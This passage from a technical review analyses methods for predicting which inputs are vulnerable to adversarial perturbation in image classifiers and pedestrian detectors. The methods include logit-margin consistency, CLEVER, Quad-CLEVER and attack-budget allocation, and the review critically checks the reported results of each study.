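They prove that margin consistency is both necessary and sufficient for a perfect detector. If a network is margin-consistent, then for every finite set of images and every perturbation budget ε, there is a threshold λ such that the images with logit margins of λ or less are exactly those with input margins of ε or less. If a network isn't margin-consistent, there is some finite set of images and some budget for which no threshold works.

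In a margin-consistent network, the threshold λ can be the logit margin of the vulnerable image with the largest input margin. Every other vulnerable image has an input margin no larger than that image's, so its logit margin is at most λ. Every robust image has a larger input margin, so its logit margin is above λ.

The other half of the proof requires only two images that the logit margin and the input margin rank in opposite orders. Suppose image A has an input margin of 0.05 and a logit margin of 2, while image B has an input margin of 0.03 and a logit margin of 4. At a budget of 0.04, B is vulnerable and A is robust. A logit-margin threshold must be at least 4 to flag B as vulnerable, so it also flags A.

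A developer who cares about only one budget doesn't need the logit margins to put every pair of images in the right order. Suppose four images have input margins of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.06 and logit margins of 2, 1, 4 and 3. Two pairs are in the wrong order, but at a budget of 0.03, a threshold between 2 and 3 still separates the vulnerable images from the rest. The theorem also doesn't cover networks that are only nearly consistent, so how well a threshold works in practice has to be tested.

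### Results on adversarially trained networks

Most of the 32 networks came from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist attack, and Ngnawé and colleagues trained the rest. They estimated the input margin of all 10,000 test images with FAB, the minimum-norm attack, and placed no limit on how far it could move an image. To check the estimates, they compared the robust accuracy under AutoAttack with the share of images that were correctly classified and had margins above 8/255. The two figures differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

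They measured margin consistency with the Kendall rank correlation, which is the share of image pairs that the two measures order the same way minus the share they order differently. Without ties, a correlation of 0.75 means that 87.5% of pairs are in the same order. For detection, they used the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable image has a smaller logit margin than a randomly chosen robust one. The false-alarm rate in the table is the share of robust images flagged when the threshold is high enough to catch 95% of the vulnerable ones. The last two rows come from additional tests with L2 perturbations and with 1,000 ImageNet images.

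| Networks | Norm and budget | Kendall correlation | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 17 networks | L-infinity, 8/255 | 0.68–0.82 | 0.93–0.98 | 13–33% |
| CIFAR-10, DI0 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, XU80 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83% |
| CIFAR-100, 13 networks | L-infinity, 8/255 | 0.74–0.85 | 0.94–0.98 | 12–30% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 networks | L2, 0.5 | 0.66–0.80 | 0.96–0.99 | 6–22% |
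| ImageNet, 5 networks | L-infinity, 4/255 | 0.63–0.78 | 0.91–0.96 | 25–36% |

The logit margin ranks images well in every network except DI0 and XU80. The paper's text gives the highest correlation as 0.86, but the highest in its table is 0.85. Detection looks better than one would expect from the correlations because the AUROC counts only pairs of images on opposite sides of the budget. Two images with nearly equal input margins are easy to put in the wrong order, but they usually fall on the same side, so these errors rarely affect the AUROC.

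The false-alarm rate, the more practical figure, was 23% for MD0, a network trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues. If half of 1,000 images were vulnerable, a threshold that caught 475 of them would also flag about 116 robust images, so about 80% of the flagged images would be vulnerable. The lift would be 1.61, out of a possible 1.69 for a selection of that size. Nazemi and Fieguth's largest selection on CIFAR-10 caught 82% of the vulnerable images and flagged 29% of the others. But they used an undefended network, a different budget and a weaker attack, so the comparison doesn't show which predictor is better.

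A threshold set for one network does not transfer to another. The logit margin that caught 95% of vulnerable images was 1.20 on one CIFAR-10 network and 11.04 on MD0. This difference is unsurprising, because multiplying all of a network's logits by a positive constant changes the margin but not the predictions. Setting the threshold therefore requires attacking a sample of images on each network.

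Consistency didn't depend on how robust the network was. One CIFAR-100 network with a robust accuracy of only 19% had a correlation of 0.83, while XU80, one of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, had 0.43. In a strongly consistent network, classes that were easier to attack had smaller logit margins, and the correlation held within each class. In a weakly consistent network, the correlation varied considerably from class to class.

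Using the exact feature-space distance instead of the logit margin changed the correlation by no more than 0.04. Ngnawé and colleagues call the effect negligible and prefer the logit margin because, by their estimate, computing the exact distance can take a second instead of microseconds. But the weight norms are the same for every image, so a developer could compute them once and then do one extra division per class. That seems worthwhile, since the exact distance cut false alarms from 31% to 26% on one CIFAR-10 network.

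### The two exceptions and the learned pseudo-margin

DI0 and XU80 were both trained with methods that enlarge input margins directly. DI0 uses the method of *MMA Training* (2018), which defines the margin as the length of the shortest successful perturbation and trains the network to increase it. XU80 uses DyART, which, according to *Does simple trump complex?* (2025), prioritizes increasing the smallest input margins. Such training might change the distances in pixel space without changing the logits to match, but the training method can't be the whole explanation. Another network trained with DI0's method, this time for L2 perturbations, had a correlation of 0.66, which was the lowest of the ten L2 networks but far above 0.28.

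For these two networks, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network, with five layers of 512 units, to predict the input margin from the features. They call its output a pseudo-margin. They estimated the margins of 5,000 training images by attack, then used 4,000 of the images to train the small network and 1,000 to validate it.

| Network | Score | Kendall correlation | AUROC | False alarms |
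|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI0 | Logit margin | 0.28 | 0.67 | 83% |
| DI0 | Pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 0.88 | 51% |
| XU80 | Logit margin | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83% |
| XU80 | Pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 0.94 | 33% |

The features of both networks therefore contain information about the distance to the boundary that the logit margin does not capture. With the pseudo-margin, XU80 is about as easy to monitor as the worst of the other CIFAR-10 networks. DI0 is still much harder, since catching 95% of its vulnerable images means also flagging half of the robust ones. The pseudo-margin requires thousands of attacks before it can score the first image, but after that each image needs only a forward pass through both networks.

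### Why a small Lipschitz constant isn't enough

A logit margin guarantees that a prediction won't change only if we know how far the logits can move. *FragileFlow* (2026) proves that a prediction with a logit margin above γ survives any change that moves each logit by less than γ/2. The highest logit falls by less than γ/2 at most, and any other logit rises by less than γ/2, so the gap between them can't close.

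If a feature extractor has Lipschitz constant L, its features move at most L times as far as its input. An image whose features are a distance D from the decision boundary therefore has an input margin of at least D/L. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses this bound in training by enlarging the margin in feature space while limiting L.

But a lower bound on the input margins doesn't determine their order. Suppose L is 10 and the features of images A and B are 5 and 2 units from the boundary. Their input margins are at least 0.5 and 0.2, but the true values could be 0.6 for A and 1.5 for B. A would then be easier to attack, despite its larger feature-space distance. Ngnawé and colleagues also point out that a network can satisfy the Lipschitz condition and still not be margin-consistent.

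*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) claims a stronger result for concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-readable attributes such as "curved beak" and then compute the class from those. It presents as a theorem that if the mapping from pixels to attributes has a finite Lipschitz constant and is locally invertible, a larger change in the attributes always requires a larger change in the pixels. A two-input mapping that leaves the first input unchanged and multiplies the second by 10 is a counterexample. Changing the first output by 1 takes an input change of 1, but changing the second output by 2 takes an input change of only 0.2.

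For the logit margin to rank images in the same order as the input margin, the network has to amplify changes by roughly the same factor near different images, at least in the directions that lead to the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues suspect that margin-consistent networks do this. They found that the input margin correlates with the distance between the features of an image and those of its nearest adversarial example, and that this distance correlates with the logit margin. These correlations fit their hypothesis but don't establish that the factor is constant.

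Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* that the logit margin can fail to identify images around which the model's scores are unstable. They prove that an image can have an arbitrarily large logit margin even if the scores around it change arbitrarily fast. In their construction, one logit is A − nt, where t is the distance moved from the image in a fixed direction, and the other is always zero. With A = 10 and n = 1,000, the image has a logit margin of 10 but lies only 0.01 from the boundary.

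The example is a good warning against treating a logit margin as a distance, but it doesn't show that the logit margin ranks images badly. The classifier is linear, so its slope is the same everywhere and the logit margin is always exactly 1,000 times the input margin. This makes the classifier perfectly margin-consistent. The ranking fails only if the slope differs enough from one image to another.

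### Undefended networks

Ngnawé and colleagues tested only adversarially trained networks because they consider the input margin uninformative when an attack can succeed on every image. For example, Asante and colleagues trained networks in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes). Robust accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 was 0.00% on all three datasets.

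The logit margin can't separate vulnerable images from robust ones if no images are robust. Even on the adversarially trained networks, Ngnawé and colleagues found the numbers of vulnerable and robust images too unequal for this test at perturbation budgets below 2/255 or above 16/255.

The theorem applies to any network, trained adversarially or not. At a much smaller budget, an undefended network also has both vulnerable and robust images, and the logit margin may or may not separate them. One reason to expect a weaker correlation in undefended networks is that adversarial training flattens the boundary, which probably makes distances easier to infer from the scores. The good results on RobustBench networks are therefore not evidence that the logit margin would have worked on Nazemi and Fieguth's VGG19. The softmax probability of the predicted class, a similar score, is a weak predictor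 in some networks.

Full neural collapse would make the logit margin exactly proportional to the feature-space distance, but Ngnawé and colleagues warn that it could also destroy margin consistency. They expect the small differences that remain between images of the same class to hold the information about distance, and they leave the effect of stronger collapse for future work.

### Estimating robust accuracy from a few hundred attacks

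If a network is margin-consistent, an evaluator can estimate its robust accuracy without attacking the whole test set. Ngnawé and colleagues attack a random sample of 500 images and choose the logit threshold that best reproduces the robust accuracy measured on that sample. They then count how many of the 10,000 test images the network classifies correctly with a logit margin above the threshold, which requires only a forward pass for each of the other 9,500 images.

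The estimates were close to the published robust accuracies for the strongly consistent networks but poor for DI0 and XU80. The researchers repeated the procedure with ten random samples of each size. For most networks, the average error was below 2 percentage points with 300 attacked images.

However, they don't report how much better this is than using the robust accuracy of the sample. If the true figure is 50%, the robust accuracy of a random sample of 300 images is off by about 2.3 points on average, and that of 500 images by about 1.7. An error just below 2 points with 300 images would be only a small improvement. With perfect margin consistency, 500 attacks would locate the threshold precisely enough to reduce the error to a fraction of a point. The method can also estimate how many images in an unlabelled collection are vulnerable, provided that someone attacks a sample of them first.

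*GREAT Score* (2023) also estimates a network's robustness from 500 images, but it uses artificial images from a generative model. The method was designed mainly to rank networks, with RobustBench as the reference.

### Inputs that an attacker has changed

The measurements so far concern clean test images, but a deployed system may also receive images that an attacker has already altered. Ngnawé and colleagues found that nearly all the adversarial examples produced by FAB had logit margins well below the detection threshold. On MD0, for example, 99% had margins at or below 0.06, while the threshold was 11.04. A monitor would have flagged them along with the vulnerable clean images.

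This is an easy test because FAB looks for the nearest boundary point, so the top two scores for the examples it finds are almost equal by design. An attacker with budget left can keep perturbing the input until the wrong class scores clearly higher than the others, as the Carlini-Wagner attack does when κ is large.

Such an input is farther from the boundary, so a high logit margin would reflect its distance correctly but wouldn't show that its label is wrong. Ngnawé and colleagues make the same point about misclassified images in general, since a vulnerable input can lie on either side of the boundary.

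An attacker could defeat the score more directly by finding inputs that have large logit margins but still lie close to the boundary. A high correlation on ordinary test images doesn't rule out such inputs, because an attacker isn't limited to ordinary images. Ngnawé and colleagues leave specially crafted inputs and inputs from sources other than the training data to future research.

### Later applications

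Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, applied the idea to microscope slides of lung tumours. They focused more on differences in staining, blur and scanners than on attackers. Such differences can push a slide towards the boundary between two tumour subtypes. They used the logit margin to identify fragile cases among 143 slides and give them more weight in training.

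Sabouri Rad and colleagues report Kendall correlations of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation as support for margin consistency. But the correlations are between the logit margin and the feature-space distance, which both come from the same linear layer. They depend on how evenly the class weights are spaced and don't involve the pixels. The paper reports no input margins measured by attack, so it doesn't replicate the earlier finding. If anything, the 0.64 correlation is evidence that the logit margin can be only a rough guide even to the feature-space distance.

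Other researchers use the logit margin to choose which training images to perturb, as in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025). Asante and colleagues compared this rule with random selection and found that it produced a more robust network on CIFAR-100, a less robust one on Tiny-ImageNet and an about equally robust one on CIFAR-10. These results reflect how useful the selected images were for training, so they are only indirect evidence of whether the images were close to the decision boundary.

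In Sridhar's experiments on bird photographs, training a network to improve its vulnerability score lowered its accuracy. The vulnerability score is the reciprocal of the distance to the decision boundary in attribute space, and that distance is again the score gap divided by the weight norm. Sridhar added a term to the training objective that rewarded larger distances. A moderate reward raised the distance from 0.46 to 14.3 and lowered accuracy from 72.2% to 70.2%. A slightly stronger reward raised the distance to about 4,250 and lowered accuracy to 61.6%, and an even stronger one raised it to 49 million and lowered accuracy to 54.9%.

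The abstract mentions the distance of over 4,200 alongside an accuracy loss of 2.2%, but in the results that distance corresponds to a loss of more than ten percentage points. It also can't be a distance between real inputs. Each of the 312 attributes has a value from 0 to 1, so no two images can be more than √312, or about 17.7, apart.

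## Predicting attack effort from slope and curvature

The logit margin does not measure how quickly the gap between two class scores closes as the pixels change, which can vary between images. One backward pass per competing class gives this rate, and more computation can show whether it rises or falls as the pixels change further.

### The score gap divided by its slope

During training, Elsayed and colleagues approximate the distance to the boundary by dividing the gap by the length of its gradient. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) derives this approximation as the distance to a plane tangent to the boundary. The approximation is exact if the gap closes at a constant rate.

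Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, checked the estimate against boundary points they located directly. They trained a 12-layer network to tell CIFAR-10 ships from planes and described each image by 200 wavelet coefficients (numbers that record its patterns at several scales) instead of its pixels. With so few inputs, several general-purpose optimisers nearly always found the same closest boundary point. The estimate was too small by a factor of about 2 for images within 0.01 of the boundary and by a factor of 20 or more for some images farther away.

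Such errors hurt a ranking only if they change the order of the images. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary compared distances, not rankings, so their result is mainly a reason not to read the estimate as a distance.

They also tried following the gradient's direction in a straight line until the label changed. The distance along that line averaged 1.06 times the true distance, which suggests that assuming a constant slope caused most of the error. This search improves the estimate with little computation, since it needs only one gradient and a few forward passes. However, for 7% of the images, the line left the range of valid images before it reached the boundary. The gradient also pointed further from the best direction as the distance grew.

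Their network used smooth units, and networks with ReLUs may be easier to predict. *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019) plots the output of ReLU networks along the gradient for 200 test points and finds the linear estimate typically accurate, especially in the largest network (6.4 million parameters). But all these points lay between the boundary of one network and the boundary of an average of several networks, so they were probably close to the boundary, where a linear estimate is most likely to be accurate.

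The estimate can also be too large if someone computes it from probabilities instead of logits. Suppose a classifier has two classes and the logit gap is 5, falling by 1 per unit of distance, so the boundary is 5 units away. The softmax turns this into a probability gap of 0.987 with a slope of only 0.0133, and dividing the gap by the slope gives an estimated distance of about 74. A slope close to zero also inflates the estimate when it is computed from logits, as in the one-input classifier, where DeepFool's first estimate from x = 0.1 was 4.95 instead of 0.9.

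### CLEVER and the steepest nearby slope

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* as a measure of robustness that doesn't depend on any attack. It replaces the slope at the image with the steepest slope anywhere nearby.

Let L be the largest gradient length of the gap f_i − f_j within a distance R of the image. L is the local Lipschitz constant of the gap. The gap can't shrink by more than L per unit of distance, so class j can't overtake class i within a distance of

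min((f_i(x) − f_j(x)) / L, R)

The smallest of these values over all the wrong classes is a lower bound on the input margin. For the one-input classifier f(x) = x² − 1, the score at x = 2 is 3, the slope at any point is 2x, and the true distance to the decision boundary is 1. Within a radius of 1 around x = 2, the steepest slope is 6, so the bound is 3/6 = 0.5. Within a radius of 5, the steepest slope is 14, and the bound drops to 3/14 ≈ 0.21.

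Checking every slope inside the radius is impossible for a deep network, so Weng and colleagues estimated L by sampling. They drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points around each image, computed the gradient at every point, and kept the largest gradient length from each batch. Extreme value theory says that if such maxima converge to a distribution, it belongs to one of three families. One of these, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper limit. Weng and colleagues fitted a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima and used its upper limit as the estimate of L.

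Computing CLEVER takes 512,000 gradients per image for each wrong class, or about 4.6 million for all nine wrong classes of a CIFAR-10 image. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed about 90,000 gradients per image in the comparison of minimum-norm attacks. CLEVER may still be useful for comparing networks, but it can't save an attacker any work.

The radius also looks too large. Weng and colleagues set R to 5 in all their experiments, while the average L2 perturbation that changed a CIFAR-10 label was about 0.2. If the sampled points are spread evenly through a ball in 3,072 dimensions, practically all lie in the outer 1% of its radius. CLEVER would then measure slopes at very noisy images, and almost never between the clean image and the boundary.

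The estimated bound was sometimes demonstrably wrong. On Inception v3, Weng and colleagues found that the L2 score exceeded the size of a successful Carlini-Wagner perturbation for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. A true lower bound cannot exceed the size of any successful perturbation. They note that the excess was fairly small, and on two other ImageNet networks it occurred for at most 4% of images. It never occurred in the L-infinity norm, but those scores were much lower than the attack distances. On ResNet-50 with a random target class, for example, the average score was 0.002, while iterative FGSM needed 0.012.

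Sampling can estimate the steepest slope well in easier cases. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compares CLEVER's estimates with guaranteed values from another method and reports an average error of about −1%. But for one network with 3,000 neurons, CLEVER's estimate jumped to about 127 at one point in training, while it was below 4 at all the others. The guaranteed method showed that the jump was an error. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, still presents CLEVER as a way to estimate local Lipschitz constants.

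### The dispute over masked gradients

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that CLEVER fails in the same way as the attacks it was supposed to replace. In his example, a staircase function rounds each pixel value to one of 255 levels before the input reaches an ordinary vulnerable network. This hardly changes the predictions, but the staircase is flat except at its jumps, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER scores the network as if no perturbation could affect it.

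CLEVER's theory excludes functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with very steep ramps. The function then meets the theory's conditions, but the ramps can be so narrow that random sampling almost never lands on one. He added that computers round every number, so in practice a smooth function can also behave like a step function. A user who gets a high score cannot tell whether the network is robust or its gradients have vanished.

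Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that they designed the score for white-box use by someone who knows how the network processes its input. That person can compute gradients as if the rounding step returned its input unchanged, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation. With this correction, two kinds of preprocessing that mask gradients didn't inflate the score on an ImageNet network. For the class the network ranked second, the average CLEVER score was 0.142 without preprocessing, 0.102 with pixel values reduced to 3 bits, and 0.115 with JPEG compression.

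The correction handles the staircase example but not the complaint about silent failures, since it works only if the user knows where the masking occurs. Goodfellow had already accepted that an informed user might get reasonable estimates. Every predictor in this section has the same weakness because they all rely on gradients.

In the same reply, Weng and colleagues proposed a version of the bound that uses second derivatives. It starts from the slope at the image and assumes that the slope steepens at the worst rate found nearby, all the way to the boundary. On a small CIFAR-10 network, with the least likely class as the target, the second-order bound averaged 0.051 and the original 0.057, while the Carlini-Wagner attack needed 0.310. The second-order bound was higher for 82% of images when the target was the runner-up class but for only 24% when it was a random class, so allowing for the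 worst possible curvature doesn't reliably bring the bound closer to the true distance.

### Quad-CLEVER

In *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, Xu, Wang and Lu (2026) predict how much work an attack will need with a score called Quad-CLEVER, which uses the curvature at the image instead of the worst curvature nearby. They apply it to object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and give the box a class and a confidence between 0 and 1. The detector discards boxes with a confidence below a threshold τ, then runs non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident of several overlapping boxes. The attacker wants the detector to miss a pedestrian.

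For a pedestrian whose box has confidence s, the gap is

g = log s − log τ

which is positive as long as the confidence is above the threshold. Let b be the length of the gradient of g with respect to the pixels, and let u be the direction of length 1 in which g falls fastest. If the attacker moves a distance r along u, the second-order Taylor expansion of the gap is

g(r) ≈ g − b·r + ½·κ·r², where κ = uᵀHu

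H is the matrix of second derivatives of g, so κ measures how the slope changes along this one line. It isn't the curvature of the decision boundary, which can be flat even where κ is large. Setting the expression to zero and taking the nearer solution gives

r = (b − √(b² − 2κg)) / κ = 2g / (b + √(b² − 2κg))

The second form also works when κ is zero, where it reduces to the first-order estimate g/b. The table shows the result for a gap of 1 and a slope of 2.

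| Curvature κ | b² − 2κg | Predicted distance |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 8 | 0.414 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.586 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | −4 | none |

With negative curvature, the gap closes faster and faster, so the boundary is nearer than the slope alone suggests. Positive curvature makes the gap close more and more slowly. If the curvature κ is above 2, the quadratic never reaches zero (at κ = 4, its minimum is 0.5), so the formula has no real solution. The detector's true confidence may still fall below the threshold farther along. Just below this limit, the prediction is very sensitive to κ, rising from 0.82 to 1 as κ increases from 1.9 to 2.

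The formula is exact for the one-input classifier because that classifier is quadratic. It gives 1 at x = 2 and 0.5 at x = 0.5, whereas the first-order estimate is 0.75 at both points.

Software can compute κ from the product Hu without building the whole matrix H, which for a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels would have about 1.5 trillion entries. Computing Hu takes a small multiple of the computation needed for a gradient. Xu and colleagues calculate the score for each detected pedestrian and use the lowest as the score for the image, because they count an attack as successful if at least one pedestrian disappears.

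The curvature term may help partly because it corrects a distortion that the logarithm introduces. Detectors usually obtain a confidence by passing a logit z through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For a pedestrian detected with confidence 0.9, a threshold of 0.25, and a logit that falls by 1 per unit of distance, the true distance to the threshold is 3.3. Dividing the gap in log confidence by its slope gives 12.8, which Quad-CLEVER reduces to 4.3. Dividing the gap in logits by its slope would give 3.3 without second derivatives.

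### Testing the score on pedestrian detectors

Xu and colleagues tested the score on YOLOv8s, a widely used detector, which they fine-tuned on each of two datasets. BDD100K contains driving scenes in varied weather and light, and EventPed contains about 9,000 outdoor scenes with pedestrians, some at night or partly hidden. They attacked each image for up to 500 iterations, with an L2 budget of 2.0 and a step size of 0.005, and recorded the iteration at which a pedestrian first disappeared. A pedestrian counted as missing only if no remaining person box had an intersection over union of at least 0.5 with the true box. This rule matters because removing one box can let a previously suppressed box take its place.

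They used PGD and TOG, an attack designed for object detectors. In *TOG*, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) reversed the training process by keeping the network's weights fixed and changing the image to lower the training loss, computed as if the image contained no objects. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) describes a version using only the part of the loss that measures whether an object is present. Both versions act on many candidate boxes at once.

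To compare the score with the number of iterations, Xu and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the images in the same order. For PGD, it was 0.975 on BDD100K and 0.922 on EventPed. For TOG, it was 0.607 and 0.701. (Another table in the paper gives 0.929 for PGD and 0.735 for TOG on EventPed, without explaining the difference.) Ngnawé and colleagues instead reported Kendall correlations for the logit margin, and these tend to be lower than Spearman correlations on the same data. For normally distributed data, a Spearman correlation of 0.975 would correspond to a Kendall correlation of about 0.86, and 0.607 to about 0.43.

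The high correlation for PGD is partly expected, because PGD lowers the confidence by following its gradient and Quad-CLEVER measures the distance along that same gradient. If every step has an L2 length of 0.005, as in the usual L2 version of PGD, the number of iterations also roughly measures distance. An image that needs 100 iterations, for example, has moved at most 0.5. In that case, the experiment compares a predicted distance along the gradient with the distance the attack travelled while following it. The correlation is good evidence that the quadratic describes the detector's confidence well, but only weak evidence that the score measures a difficulty common to all attacks.

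Xu and colleagues suggest that interactions between several people weaken the prediction. TOG is a better test of this than attacks that concentrate on the easiest pedestrian. On BDD100K, the correlation for TOG fell from 0.74 for images with one person to 0.50 for images with three, but on EventPed it rose from 0.68 to 0.75, so the explanation doesn't fit both datasets.

PGD and TOG largely agreed on which images were hard to attack. Of the 20% of images that needed the most PGD iterations, 71% on BDD100K and 80% on EventPed were also among the hardest 20% for TOG, where chance would give 20%. The hardest 20% by Quad-CLEVER score included 85% of PGD's hardest 20% on BDD100K, and 73% of PGD's and 65% of TOG's on EventPed. On EventPed, the attacks agreed with each other more than the score agreed with either, so some images are hard for a reason that the slope and curvature at the starting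 point don't capture.

Xu and colleagues don't compare Quad-CLEVER with anything simpler, and Nazemi and Fieguth's experiments also lack a simpler baseline. A comparison with the first-order estimate g/b would show whether the curvature term helps, and a comparison with the gap g would show whether gradients help at all. The gap alone could predict attack effort quite well. With a threshold of 0.25, a pedestrian detected with a confidence of 0.26 has a gap of 0.039, while one detected at 0.9 has a gap of 1.28, about 33 times as large. An image that contains one faint, distant pedestrian is easy to attack under the "at least one" rule, and this is already visible in the detector's output.

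The evidence also comes from one preprint, published in September 2026, and one detector architecture. It covers only L2 perturbations, although Chow and colleagues originally tested TOG with an L-infinity budget. Under that norm, the fastest direction changes every pixel value by the same amount, so both b and κ would differ.

### Moving iterations to the hard images

An attacker with a fixed amount of compute could use the score to give easy images fewer iterations and hard images more. Xu and colleagues place each image on a logarithmic scale between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the scores, then use its position to set the number of iterations between a minimum and a maximum. If the percentiles were 0.01 and 1, and the limits were 20 and 200 iterations, an image with a score of 0.1 would be halfway along the scale and get 110 iterations.

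They compared this with three alternatives. Random allocation shuffles the same budgets among the images. Uniform allocation gives every image about the average budget. The fixed-budget curve shows the success rate at a range of uniform budgets, and they took its value at the same average number of iterations. The table gives the gain in success rate, in percentage points, and the iterations saved per image at an equal success rate.

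| Dataset and attack | Gain over random | Gain over uniform | Gain over fixed-budget curve | Iterations saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, PGD | 5.78 | 3.45 | 3.08 | 11.42 |
| BDD100K, TOG | 5.00 | 2.52 | 1.50 | 2.36 |
| EventPed, PGD | 1.69 | −0.41 | 0.58 | 2.25 |
| EventPed, TOG | 0.07 | 2.67 | 0.92 | 2.13 |

The 5.78-point gain in the abstract is over random allocation, which no attacker would choose. The best gain over uniform allocation is 3.45 points. The uniform and fixed-budget columns differ by as much as 1.75 points, though they should nearly agree because both describe an attack that treats every image alike. The gains on EventPed are therefore too small to mean much.

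The savings count only attack iterations, not the computation needed for the score. Scoring each pedestrian in the image takes a gradient and a Hessian-vector product, which together require at least as much computation as two gradients. That would offset nearly all of the savings in three of the four rows, where the attack is about two iterations shorter. Only the 11.42 iterations saved for PGD on BDD100K clearly exceed the added computation.

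An attack that stops as soon as it succeeds can make the prediction unnecessary. If one image needs 5 iterations and another needs 95, giving each 50 succeeds only on the first, while an accurate prediction succeeds on both with a total of 100. An attack that checks for success after each iteration, with a limit of 95 per image, also succeeds on both in 100 iterations. Xu and colleagues measure effort by the iterations allocated to each image, although one of their plots shows the iterations executed, so it is unclear how much of the gain from prediction would remain against an attack that stops early.

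With early stopping, an attack wastes effort on images it never gets the classifier to mislabel, so it can save work by abandoning them. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach for image classifiers. Its attack restarts many times. Before each restart, it sorts the images by the gap between the best wrong class's logit and the correct class's logit after the previous attempt, and drops those on which it has made the least progress. The share it drops rises by ten percentage points per restart until it reaches 90%, then more slowly to 97%. The remaining images get more iterations.

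This attack found a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on every one of nearly 50 defended networks, by 0.1 percentage points on average, with about a tenth of the forward passes. Better starting points account for some of this. When Liu and colleagues added the dropping rule to a PGD attack that already had the better starting points, robust accuracy fell by a further 0.04 to 0.14 points on three networks and by 1.36 points on a fourth.

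Which policy works better depends on whether the hard images are slow to attack or impossible to attack within the perturbation budget. On an adversarially trained classifier, about half the images may have input margins larger than the budget, and extra iterations on those images are wasted. The pedestrian detectors were not adversarially trained, so more of their hard images were probably just slow to attack. EventPed seems to fall in between. Xu and colleagues report that its success rate was lower and rose less as they added iterations, which would explain why moving iterations to its hardest images gained so little.

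## Whether vulnerability belongs to the input or to the network

Every predictor described so far uses the scores, features or gradients of the network under attack. If an image were vulnerable mainly because of what it shows, researchers could measure its vulnerability on one network and reuse the result on others. Nazemi and Fieguth lean towards this view, suggesting that their selection reflects the data and the decision boundary much more than the attack. But a decision boundary belongs to a particular network, so their explanation doesn't establish whether the same images would be vulnerable on another one.

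Adversarial training reduces the number of images that are vulnerable at a given perturbation budget, so that number depends on the network. But ranking the images by input margin could still give much the same order on an undefended network and an adversarially trained one, even if every margin is larger on the second.

### Agreement between attacks

For a given network and norm, each image has one input margin, whatever the attack. Two attacks can rank images differently only if they use different norms or if at least one of them misses the nearest boundary point. In *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, Raina and Gales (2023) tested how much rankings differ between attacks on three undefended networks for CIFAR-10 and three for CIFAR-100. They ranked images by the smallest FGSM perturbation that changed each image's label, then compared this ranking with those from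 five other attacks: PGD, iterative FGSM, Carlini-Wagner, L-BFGS and JSMA, which changes a few pixels by a large amount.

The other attacks' Spearman rank correlations with FGSM ranged from 0.82 to 0.95. For normally distributed data, an attack with a correlation in this range would put 81% to 90% of image pairs in the same order as FGSM. Even JSMA, which works very differently from FGSM, had correlations of 0.84 to 0.91. All the comparisons involved FGSM, which takes a single step and can jump over a wrong class, so the stronger attacks may agree with one another more closely than these figures suggest.

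Raina and Gales found a very different result for text classifiers in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023). Rankings of film reviews and tweets by their vulnerability to two word-replacement attacks, TextFooler and BAE, were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.17. On one network, four attacks fooled the classifier on 76%, 61%, 73% and 74% of the reviews, and at least one of them succeeded on 97%, close to the 99% or so expected if the attacks had succeeded independently. Raina and Gales explain that each attack permits different word substitutions, so a review that is easy to change under one attack's rules may be hard to change under another's. Attacks on images agree largely because they may all alter any pixel. An input is therefore vulnerable only relative to the changes the attacker may make.

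### A detector trained on other networks

Raina and Gales tested whether different networks share their vulnerable images, which agreement between attacks on one network doesn't show. They built a detector from three networks (VGG-19, ResNeXt and DenseNet) and used it to predict which images would be vulnerable on a fourth, a Wide ResNet that the detector had no access to.

The study uses two thresholds because no sharp line separates visible changes from invisible ones. An image counts as attackable if a perturbation smaller than 0.05 changes its label, and as robust if changing the label takes a perturbation larger than 0.39. Images in between count as neither. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the thresholds are about 13 and 99 brightness steps, both above the usual limit of 8.

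For each of the three known networks, they trained a small network with a single hidden layer to convert an image's features h into a probability of being attackable:

p = σ(W₁ σ(W₀ h))

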